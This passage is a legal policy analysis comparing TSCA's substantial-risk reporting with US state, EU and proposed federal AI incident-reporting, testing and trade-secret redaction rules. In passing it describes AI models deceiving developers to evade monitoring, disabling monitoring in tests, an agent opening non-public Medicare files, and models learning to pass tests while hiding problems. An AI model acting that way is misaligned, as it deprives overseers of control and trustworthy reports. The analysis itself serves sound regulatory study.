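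Outsiders could answer part of the question by comparing editions of the public Inventory, which appears about every six months, and looking for names that have moved onto it. The larger test will come later, because the first list covered only about six weeks of filings from summer 2016. Production reports for that year came in until the end of October, so their claims were still expiring this autumn. Claims from the Inventory reports start to expire in August 2027, and EPA expects claims for many chemical names to expire in 2028.

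The time limit does not apply to most claims that companies made before 22 June 2016, so the company that reported infertile rats in February of that year can probably keep its own name secret without renewing its claim. Someone would have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to make EPA review that claim. But if the company or another manufacturer reported the chemical as active in 2017 or 2018 and again claimed the chemical's name as confidential, that claim will come up for renewal within two years.

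## AI reporting and testing duties compared with TSCA's

Section 8(e) requires a chemical company to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, even if the chemical has not yet harmed anyone. This duty is triggered by information, whereas most of the reporting rules that legislators have written for AI are triggered by a defined incident, such as an injury or a theft. A company that finds birth defects in rats exposed to its chemical has 30 days to tell EPA. Under most of the AI rules, test results showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a reportable incident.

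The US rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California, New York, Illinois and the main bill in Congress all set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that few companies can afford.

### Incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

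- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results (weights are the numbers, set in training, that make up the model)
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

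The last kind does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

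New York and Illinois adopted much the same list. According to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical.

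The main difference is the reporting deadline. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

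The incident reports can be very short. Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. New York's new oversight office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can probably ask for more because it has the power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A TSCA section 8(e) notice has to describe the effects and identify the source of the evidence, so EPA scientists have something to evaluate from the first day.

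California can fine a large developer, one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only New York's Attorney General can enforce that state's law, and injured people cannot sue under it, according to IRMI.

Because the first and third kinds of incident require an injury, a developer whose model weights were all stolen would not have to report the theft to any of these states unless someone was hurt as a result. TSCA does not require an injury, so a company that finds groundwater contamination meeting EPA's criteria must report it even if nobody has drunk the water.

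California and Illinois collect some evidence of risk even when no incident has occurred. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, every three months or on another schedule. This helps because developers use their newest models internally before anyone else can. But the summary covers only what the developer chose to assess, and a developer that finds something the day after sending one summary can wait three months to report it.

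California's law also protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An employee who sees an alarming test result can take it to the authorities before any incident occurs, though the employer has no duty to do the same. Large developers must give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send those who use it monthly updates on what the company has done. Similarly, EPA expects a chemical company to reply in writing to an employee who reports a finding.

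### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires both reporting and testing. Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

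The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of model weights), ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

The code also has a provision closer to section 8(e). A signatory gives the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, with the results of its evaluations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. A worrying test result on a released model could therefore require an update, but one on a model still in development would generally not reach the AI Office until release. Since August 2026 the Commission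 has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four kinds of incident as the states but does not require that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. The developer would have 72 hours from forming a reasonable belief to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report. TSCA has never required this of EPA, which left notices unread for years. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

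The bill would also require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess how well it controls catastrophic risks. The organization would report at least every six months. It would have seven days to tell the government if new information, new capabilities or changes to a model invalidated its earlier finding that the developer was managing those risks acceptably. In this respect the bill goes further than section 8(e), which puts no such duty on a chemical company's outside laboratory.

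The standard for those seven-day reports is weaker, though. Under the bill, a risk is acceptably managed if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under section 8(e), a chemical's benefits do not affect whether a risk is substantial. An assessor who finds a new danger but thinks the model's benefits outweigh it could conclude that the earlier finding still stands.

The bill closest to section 8(e) is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 25 June. It would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once they know or reasonably believe that "reportable activity" has occurred. Developers would have to report capabilities that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, evidence that a model can greatly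 speed up AI research without being prompted, and attempts by a model to evade oversight. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's conduct prevented serious harm.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, and the Secretary could subpoena records, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide for. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Commerce would develop the thresholds in consultation with developers. No developer would be covered until Commerce had done so.

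| Rule | What starts the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSCA section 8(e) | Information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days | EPA | In force since 1977 |
| California SB 53 | Incident, mostly with injury | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident, mostly with injury | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
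| Illinois SB 315 | Incident, mostly with injury | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident, mostly without injury | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capability, conduct or near miss | 7 days | Secretary of Commerce | Bill |

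Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By 18 November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress. If it passed as written, states could not enforce laws that impose new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, so the federal trigger would largely replace the state ones.

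Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, it would require developers to disclose material safety risks and report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards or loss of control. These duties would cover both information and events, but the framework is an outline, and much would depend on how a bill defined "material". Democrats won the Senate in November, so Cantwell is in line to chair the committee.

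### What each rule would have captured

Four invented cases illustrate the differences. Each answer is a reading of the legal text, and no court has interpreted any of these AI provisions. The last column applies the test in TSCA section 8(e) as if it covered AI models.

| Case | State laws | EU Act and code | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | A duty like section 8(e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
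| A test before release shows that a model can give beginners serious help with a biological weapon | No | Not as an incident, but in the report due around release | Not as an incident | Yes | Yes |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| During ordinary work, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Not without serious harm | Only if it shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
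| A model switches off its monitoring in a test designed to tempt it | No | Not as an incident | No | Only if it suggests the same behaviour in real use | Yes |

The last row matters most for the comparison with chemicals. California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act do not require reports of deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. EPA, however, treats the results of rat studies as reportable, even though those studies are also designed to elicit harm. Laboratories give the animals far more of the chemical than any worker would swallow, because a small group of animals would otherwise seldom show an effect.

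The exclusion exists because a developer may run thousands of such tests on a single model, and a model that misbehaves when a tester has practically asked it to may never do so otherwise. The AI Incident Reporting Act handles this better, excluding such behaviour only when the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly in deployment. But the developer would have to judge how relevant its own test was, and could do so in its own favour. EPA took that judgement away from chemical companies for the most serious effects.

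In the first case, no incident has occurred, but the developer has learned that its model is dangerous, which is the situation section 8(e) is meant for. The state laws would require a large developer to publish a summary of the assessment when it released the model. If it only used the model internally, the result could reach California or Illinois in a quarterly summary. A developer could therefore know for months that its model was dangerous without breaking the incident rules.

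### The Medicare files

The deadlines are easier to judge against a real case. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out computer tasks largely by itself) opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The table assumes that every rule was already in force and covered the agent's model. It gives the due dates for the earliest and latest days in August on which OpenAI could have learned of the access.

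| Rule | Would it cover the access? | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as loss of control | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code, deadline for cybersecurity breaches | Doubtful | 6 August | 5 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Very likely, as unauthorised access | 8 August | 7 September |
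| California | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September |
| A duty like section 8(e) | Very likely | 31 August | 30 September |

The state laws probably don't cover the incident because nobody died or suffered bodily injury. They would cover it only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is doubtful whether the European rules apply, because the files belonged to an Australian agency and those rules define a breach of rights by reference to EU law. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that an agent which opened the wrong files while doing its assigned task was still under control.

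Where a rule did apply, a report on 10 September would have missed any deadline of a week or less, whichever day in August OpenAI found out. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August, and section 8(e)'s 30-day deadline only if it had found out on or after 11 August. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have been 7 to 37 days late, with a maximum penalty of $7 million to $37 million. The maximum would have been $6 million to $66 million under the AI Incident Reporting Act, and $1 million under California's law however late the report came. DuPont's settlement is a reason to expect actual penalties below the maximums that accrue daily.

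None of the deadlines would have shortened the longest delay, the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, because none would have started until then. If the agent's activity logs recorded the access in June, a regulator using EPA's "prudent person" test could argue that the 30 days started earlier. But that test does not require a company to search for information, so a log that nobody had reason to read would probably not have started the 30-day period. A duty to review AI agents' logs might shorten the delay more than any change to the reporting deadline.

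None of the US rules requires a developer to tell a foreign government if the developer's AI agent has opened that government's files. The reports go to a state office or to the Department of Commerce, which could pass them on to the foreign government.

An information-triggered duty would have made a bigger difference if there had been evidence before June. Suppose a developer's tests in May show that its agent opens files it has no permission to open in three runs out of 100. Under the event-triggered rules, the developer can continue without reporting the result. Under a duty like section 8(e), it would have to decide whether the result reasonably supported a conclusion of substantial risk. If so, the notice would be due before the agent reached anybody's health records.

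### Who can order a test

The three state laws leave the choice of tests to developers. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm, but the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements. A developer that adopts an undemanding framework and follows it should pass the audit.

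The FRONTIER Act has the nearest equivalent to section 4. The Under Secretary could require any of the largest developers to obtain an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the developer had made recommended corrections, or monitor significant changes in risk, for instance after an incident. The bill does not require a statement of need, which EPA must write for most of its test orders, and the Under Secretary would not have to try existing data first. The power would probably be quicker to use than EPA's, but it would apply to far fewer companies, and the bill does not specify who chooses the tests in an assessment.

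The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The company must give the evaluators access. Government testing is more practical for AI than for chemicals because there are few models to test and testers can often use the same interface as customers, whereas animal studies of a chemical can take two years. But an outside team may lack the developer's knowledge of how to draw out everything the model can do.

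Government testing of AI models in the United States began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the federal AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. EPA's voluntary programs produced more data than its test rules but left gaps where no company volunteered. A government that relies on agreements to test AI likewise cannot make an unwilling developer take part.

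Cantwell's framework would have government and independent experts test models continuously and would require independent audits before release. Requiring evidence before sale would be closer to the European chemicals law, or to the draft of TSCA that Congress abandoned, than to TSCA's current section 4.

### Arguments for copying section 8(e)

AI companies, like chemical companies, hold most of the evidence about their products. They see how their models behave in internal use and know which results surprised them. Outsiders can test a released model but need permission to test an unreleased one, and the most capable models spend their first weeks or months unreleased.

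Waiting for an incident is also a poor way to learn about the harms these laws are most concerned with, because the first proof of harm from AI could be a disaster. The argument for reporting slow chemical harms early was instead that proof takes decades. A regulator can learn from a leaking drum and prevent the next leak. But by the time 50 people have died from a weapon that a model helped to make, the model may be in use around the world, and if thieves have copied its weights, the developer could not recall them even if ordered to.

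Section 8(e) also offers a tested standard that requires more than suspicion but less than proof. The AI equivalent of EPA's list of the gravest effects would be the short list of capabilities that developers already test for, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Incident Reporting Act's list of reportable capabilities is similar.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should report safety-critical information about their systems to government, industry and civil society, because developers have access to it and others need it to prepare. When the paper was written, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required companies training the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Trump revoked the order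 on his first day back in office in January 2025. The state laws that followed mostly required reports of incidents instead, so California's and New York's reporting duties are narrower in this respect than the earlier federal policy.

### Where the comparison with chemicals weakens

Because a chemical does not change, a study that found cleft palates in rats in 1990 is still evidence about it today, and EPA can use the study when it assesses a similar chemical. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and may have corrected a reported behaviour by the time an official reads about it. These frequent updates are a good argument against a 30-day deadline and for requiring follow-up reports, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does. They are a weaker argument against reporting test results at all, because developers often build new models by much the same methods as the old ones, so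 a problem in one is a reason to look for it in the next.

Test results are also less dependable for AI models than for chemicals, because a developer can train a model until it stops misbehaving in the tests. That training may only teach the model to behave well in situations that resemble a test. If reporting leads to penalties for whatever the tests catch, developers have more reason to train this way. A drop in reports could then mean that models are safer or that their problems are better hidden, and the regulator would need to examine the models to find out which.

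Toxicologists have standard protocols for many studies, so a company and EPA can usually agree on what counts as a significant increase in tumours. AI evaluations have few such protocols. The same model can fail a test with one set of instructions and pass it with better tools and more attempts, and two companies that measure "help with biological weapons" may be measuring different things.

The lack of standards weakens a testing duty more than a reporting duty. If a test shows that a model can break into a secured network, the model can do it, however unusual the test. A failed attempt is much less informative, because a better test might have succeeded. Section 8(e) concerns bad news, which is fairly reliable even without agreed methods. Section 4 exists partly to obtain reassurance, and an agency that orders an evaluation has to specify a test whose good result would be evidence of safety.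 In *Vinyl Institute*, EPA lost an order because it had not publicly explained its choices, even though chemical testing has decades of established methods.

About 35 companies a year send EPA substantial-risk notices, and the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire independent assessors would cover only a handful of developers. With so few firms, a government could station inspectors in each one to watch tests as they happen, which might work better than a general duty to send in notices. But inspection requires staff, legal access and enough technical skill to recognise a problem, while a reporting duty relies on the company's own experts to recognise it. A regulator could use both inspectors and a reporting duty.

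Vague notices would probably not flood a small office. If five developers each sent one notice a week, the office would receive 260 a year, less than half of what EPA gets. At EPA's 7.1 hours a notice, that is about 1,850 hours, or one full-time job. If reading a report about a model took ten times as long, the office would need nine or ten people, which a ministry could afford but a small state office might not. Flooding is more likely if companies report defensively. Under a vague rule with penalties of up to $2 million a day, a cautious lawyer would send everything, and the office would have to find the important result among hundreds of unimportant ones.

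A vague rule also creates work for the agency that has to explain it. EPA's guidance on contamination raised so many questions that the agency suspended it for twelve years. "Loss of control" could cause similar trouble, because it can be read broadly enough to include every agent that strays outside its test environment for a few seconds, or narrowly enough to leave out the Medicare files.

The most serious objection to a duty to report bad results is that it discourages companies from looking for them, as it does for chemicals that nobody has to test. AI developers have more reason to test than chemical companies did. They measure capabilities anyway because customers pay for them, and testing whether a model can find software flaws is similar to testing whether it can attack software. Developers have much less incentive to test whether a model deceives them, since few customers pay for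 the answer. If the government required developers to report deception found in tests but could not require the tests, it could end up with less evidence than it has now.

The AI Incident Reporting Act tries to reduce this effect by limiting how reports can be used. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit against the developer that filed it, and the government could not use the information to regulate or take enforcement action against the developer, except to enforce the reporting rule itself. Agencies could still use it to respond to a danger to national security or the public. TSCA gives companies no such protection. The bill's protection would make honest reporting less risky for developers, but regulating a developer is hard to distinguish from preventing a danger, and a developer facing an unwelcome order would have good reason to dispute which one it was.

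### What developers have supported

Developers have mostly accepted rules about incidents and published frameworks, but they disagree more about who should write those rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it passed. A month earlier, OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

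In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relied on a Politico report. The draft would require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and submit to periodic evaluation by independent assessors registered with the Commerce Department. Assessors who found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment, and Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt the model. The draft would also override certain state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

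Under this draft, a finding triggers the assessors' duty even if no one has been harmed. But the threshold is far higher than section 8(e)'s, because the assessors would have to find that a catastrophe was imminent. Most test results that raise concern would fall short of that, and the government would learn of them only if the developer disclosed them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

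## Trade-secret claims over AI evaluations

A duty to publish evaluations does little good if the developer can remove the results. For decades EPA accepted claims that a chemical's name was secret, so people could read toxicity studies without learning which substance was tested. Several laws now require AI developers to publish safety documents, and all of these laws let developers redact trade secrets.

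### What in an evaluation could be a trade secret

Almost anything a company keeps secret can be a trade secret if the secrecy makes it valuable. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives examples such as a model's architecture, its training data and "knowledge of what does not work". Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, adds that even the fact that a developer has achieved or is pursuing a capability could be a trade secret.

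Most parts of an AI evaluation could qualify as trade secrets. Test questions are expensive when biologists or security specialists have to write them. A cheap method for bringing out a model's abilities would save a rival money. Rivals can get an idea of a developer's costs from the computing power used in training, and they can learn from news of a new capability that a line of research works. A safeguard's failure could also qualify, as knowledge of what does not work, although a regulator would badly want to know about it.

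Evaluation scores are harder to claim as trade secrets once a model is on sale, because competitors can run many of the tests themselves. But competitors usually cannot repeat tests the developer ran with the model's safeguards switched off, so those scores could remain secret.

Developers also have a reason to keep test questions secret that is unrelated to competitors. Questions posted online can end up in training data, and a good score then proves very little. Toxicologists can publish their protocols freely because publication does not change how animals respond to a chemical.

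### What each law lets a developer remove

California, New York and Illinois use almost the same wording on redactions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of California's law, permits redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the removed text for five years, but the law does not require it to show that text to the state.

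The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this wording. It also authorises the state's new AI office to consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requiring developers to send the office their safety frameworks. New York could therefore probably obtain the full texts by regulation.

Illinois requires large developers to give one outsider, their yearly auditor, the unredacted versions of everything they publish under the Act. This requirement starts in 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins. A developer can make the auditor read the documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The audit covers the redaction rule as well as the framework, so the auditor should report unnecessary redactions. The state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, even if it asks for more. The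 Illinois General Assembly also exempted any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, though the Act does not require anyone to give the state one.

The EU AI Act requires developers to give documentation to the AI Office, but not to publish their evaluations. The Office must protect trade secrets, with an exception taken from EU trade-secret law for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The code of practice asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not ask them to explain each removal. The AI Office receives the full versions, except for anything that national-security law requires a signatory to withhold.

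The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. Developers could redact their frameworks and release reports on much the same grounds as in the states, and also to protect "risk-prevention mechanisms". They would have to send the Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy, and the Under Secretary could set standards for how they justify redactions. The bill would allow redactions to the reports of independent verification organizations only "to the extent reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought one of these redactions too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it, if necessary by reading the full report in private.

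| Law or bill | Justification required | Who can see the full version | How someone can contest a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published description of each redaction | Nobody outside the developer by right | No set procedure |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Nobody by right, unless the office adopts a rule | No set procedure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Yearly auditor, from 2028 | Auditor can criticise it, but there is no set procedure |
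| EU AI Act and code | None for each removal | AI Office | No set procedure for the public summary |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same as the states, with possible federal standards | Under Secretary; Attorney General for assessment reports | Officials can request a review of redactions in assessment reports |

The addition of "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying because the phrase could cover most of what a framework describes, including information the public needs to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer does have good reason to hide exactly how its filters detect a request for help with a weapon.

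Developers also have less need to redact than these rules suggest, because they decide how much to write. The state laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a developer can omit an awkward detail without marking a redaction. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have made developers describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". California's enacted law requires them only to describe how they "approach" a list of subjects, while New York's requires a description "in detail". All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition should limit the worst omissions.

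Reports that go only to the state are even more secret. The public-records laws of California, New York and Illinois do not cover incident reports or summaries of risks from internal use. The public will get yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Readers will not be able to tell which models were involved. EPA, by contrast, publishes individual substantial-risk notices.

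### Hattingh's argument and the laws that followed

Hattingh's article, published two weeks before California enacted SB 53, discussed bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection, but he objected that the bills settled every conflict between secrecy and disclosing safety information in favour of secrecy.

One of his concerns was legitimate redactions. He imagines a new and very efficient test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. The developer could lawfully remove the whole description, and nobody outside could then judge whether the test was any good. His other concern was doubtful claims. Whether something is a trade secret often becomes clear only when a court decides, and until then a company has every reason to assume that it is. He argued that if nobody can check the claim, the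 law treats redactions as "presumptively valid".

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first is a public-interest limit, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The second would require the developer to send its redactions and reasons to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer and considering other ways to disclose the information. The developer would then publish a corrected version. Hattingh thought the first change mattered more because it would also set expectations about how governments will treat AI trade secrets.

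None of the three state laws includes either change, and the New York and Illinois laws give officials less access than he had described. He reported that every bill except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document, and that New York's gave its homeland security division the same right. Governor Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The replacement text omits this access, as does the Illinois law. California also dropped a plan for outside audits starting in 2030.

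"Presumptively valid" fairly describes how these laws will work in practice, but it slightly overstates the law. All three states permit only "necessary" redactions and penalise a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. An attorney general could therefore sue over an unnecessary redaction and demand the removed text as evidence, provided the five years have not run out, but she would have to start the case without knowing what had been removed.

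The FRONTIER Act comes closer to Hattingh's second proposal, since officials would hold the full text and could dispute a redaction. But its review procedure covers only assessment reports, and the public could not start a review. It also has no public-interest limit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Act's override of state transparency laws is aimed at those of California, New York and Illinois. The override would probably also stop a state from adopting Hattingh's first proposal.

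### Why a company's expectations matter

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about health and safety data that Monsanto had given EPA to register its pesticides. A 1978 amendment to the pesticide law allowed EPA to disclose such data. The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning that it had spent money on the data with good reason to think they would stay confidential.

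The answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality for data submitted before 1972, when the law made no such promise, or after the 1978 amendment, when it knew the new terms as it applied for a registration. The Court left the law in force because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards, contrary to Hattingh's account that it struck down part of the law.

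In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for New England went further. Massachusetts wanted to publish the ingredients of tobacco products where this could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally protected their recipes. The ruling does not bind courts in California, New York or Illinois, and it is hard to reconcile with the part of *Monsanto* about data from before 1972. Still, it shows that when governments have not traditionally required disclosure, companies can use that history to make a constitutional argument against it.

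This is why Hattingh wanted the public-interest limit in the first AI laws. A developer that creates a secret after the limit takes effect knows that the limit applies, but one that has redacted freely for ten years can argue that it invested in the expectation of secrecy. Chemical companies have had notice since 1976 that EPA may release their health studies. They had a stronger argument that they relied on secrecy for chemical names, which EPA protected for nearly 30 years.

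Acting early is more urgent for some kinds of information than for others. A developer's methods may last through several generations of models, so an expectation that they will stay confidential could last too. Facts about one model, such as its scores, lose their value quickly, and a legislature that acts late can still set new terms for the next model. Developers probably have the strongest expectation of confidentiality for the incident reports and risk summaries they send to the states, since the law explicitly keeps these out of public records. A state could change that rule for future reports, but releasing old ones would be much like disclosing the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978.

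Legislators can reduce the risk by offering something in return. Hattingh suggests a registration, protection from some lawsuits or, "arguably", the right to take part in a market. The last is doubtful because the Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that selling an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for property. A state could also pay compensation, but the sum could be enormous for a leading developer's most valuable methods. Hattingh thinks other constitutional objections, such as compelled speech, are easier to meet if the law requires only factual statements related to safety.

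### One evaluation report under the 2016 rules

A hypothetical report can test how well the Lautenberg Act's rules would fit AI evaluations. A developer finishes it on 15 January 2027, a month before releasing the model it describes. With the safeguards off, beginners using the model completed 12 of 20 steps in planning a biological weapon, while others with only the internet completed 5. The report lists the steps and the test questions. It describes the software tools and 300 hours of expert work used to draw out the model's abilities, and gives the computing power used in training. Testers got past the safeguards in 4 of 100 attempts, and the report quotes the wording that worked. It also mentions a stronger model, still in training, that completed 17 steps.

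The table assumes that the developer must send the whole report to an agency, as chemical companies do, and that the agency publishes whatever the developer cannot justify withholding. The table also treats the evaluation as a health and safety study and the training recipe as a manufacturing process.

| Item | Under rules like those of 2016 | Does the result make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 12 and 5 out of 20 | Public | Yes |
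| The 20 steps and the questions | Public, as underlying data | No: they outline a weapons project, and publication spoils the test |
| Tools and 300 hours of expert work | Public, as part of the study's method | Mostly, if the description is general |
| Computing power used in training | Secret, without written reasons | Partly: it says little about danger, but developers could give reasons |
| Failure rate of 4 in 100 | Public | Yes |
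| Wording that got past the safeguards | Public, as underlying data | No: anyone could use it |
| Stronger model's 17 out of 20 | Probably secret until release | No: employees may already be using that model |

Denying trade-secret protection to safety findings works well for the scores and the failure rate. To claim them as commercial secrets under the Act's four-part statement, a developer would probably have to argue that they would put customers off, and trade-secret law does not exist to prevent that kind of harm. The model's name would also have to be public, because scores for an unnamed model would be of little use, like a toxicity study on an unnamed additive. For the unreleased model, legislators could copy EPA's practice of giving a unique identifier to chemicals with secret names. Readers could then see that an unnamed model had completed 17 steps and connect the result to the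 product when it was released.

Requiring companies to justify confidentiality claims in writing also suits AI evaluations. A developer would have to explain what a rival could do with the training figure, and why the rival could not work out the tools from the released model. To save work for companies and EPA, the 2016 Act exempts manufacturing processes from this requirement, but AI does not need the exemption because only a handful of developers would be making a few dozen claims each.

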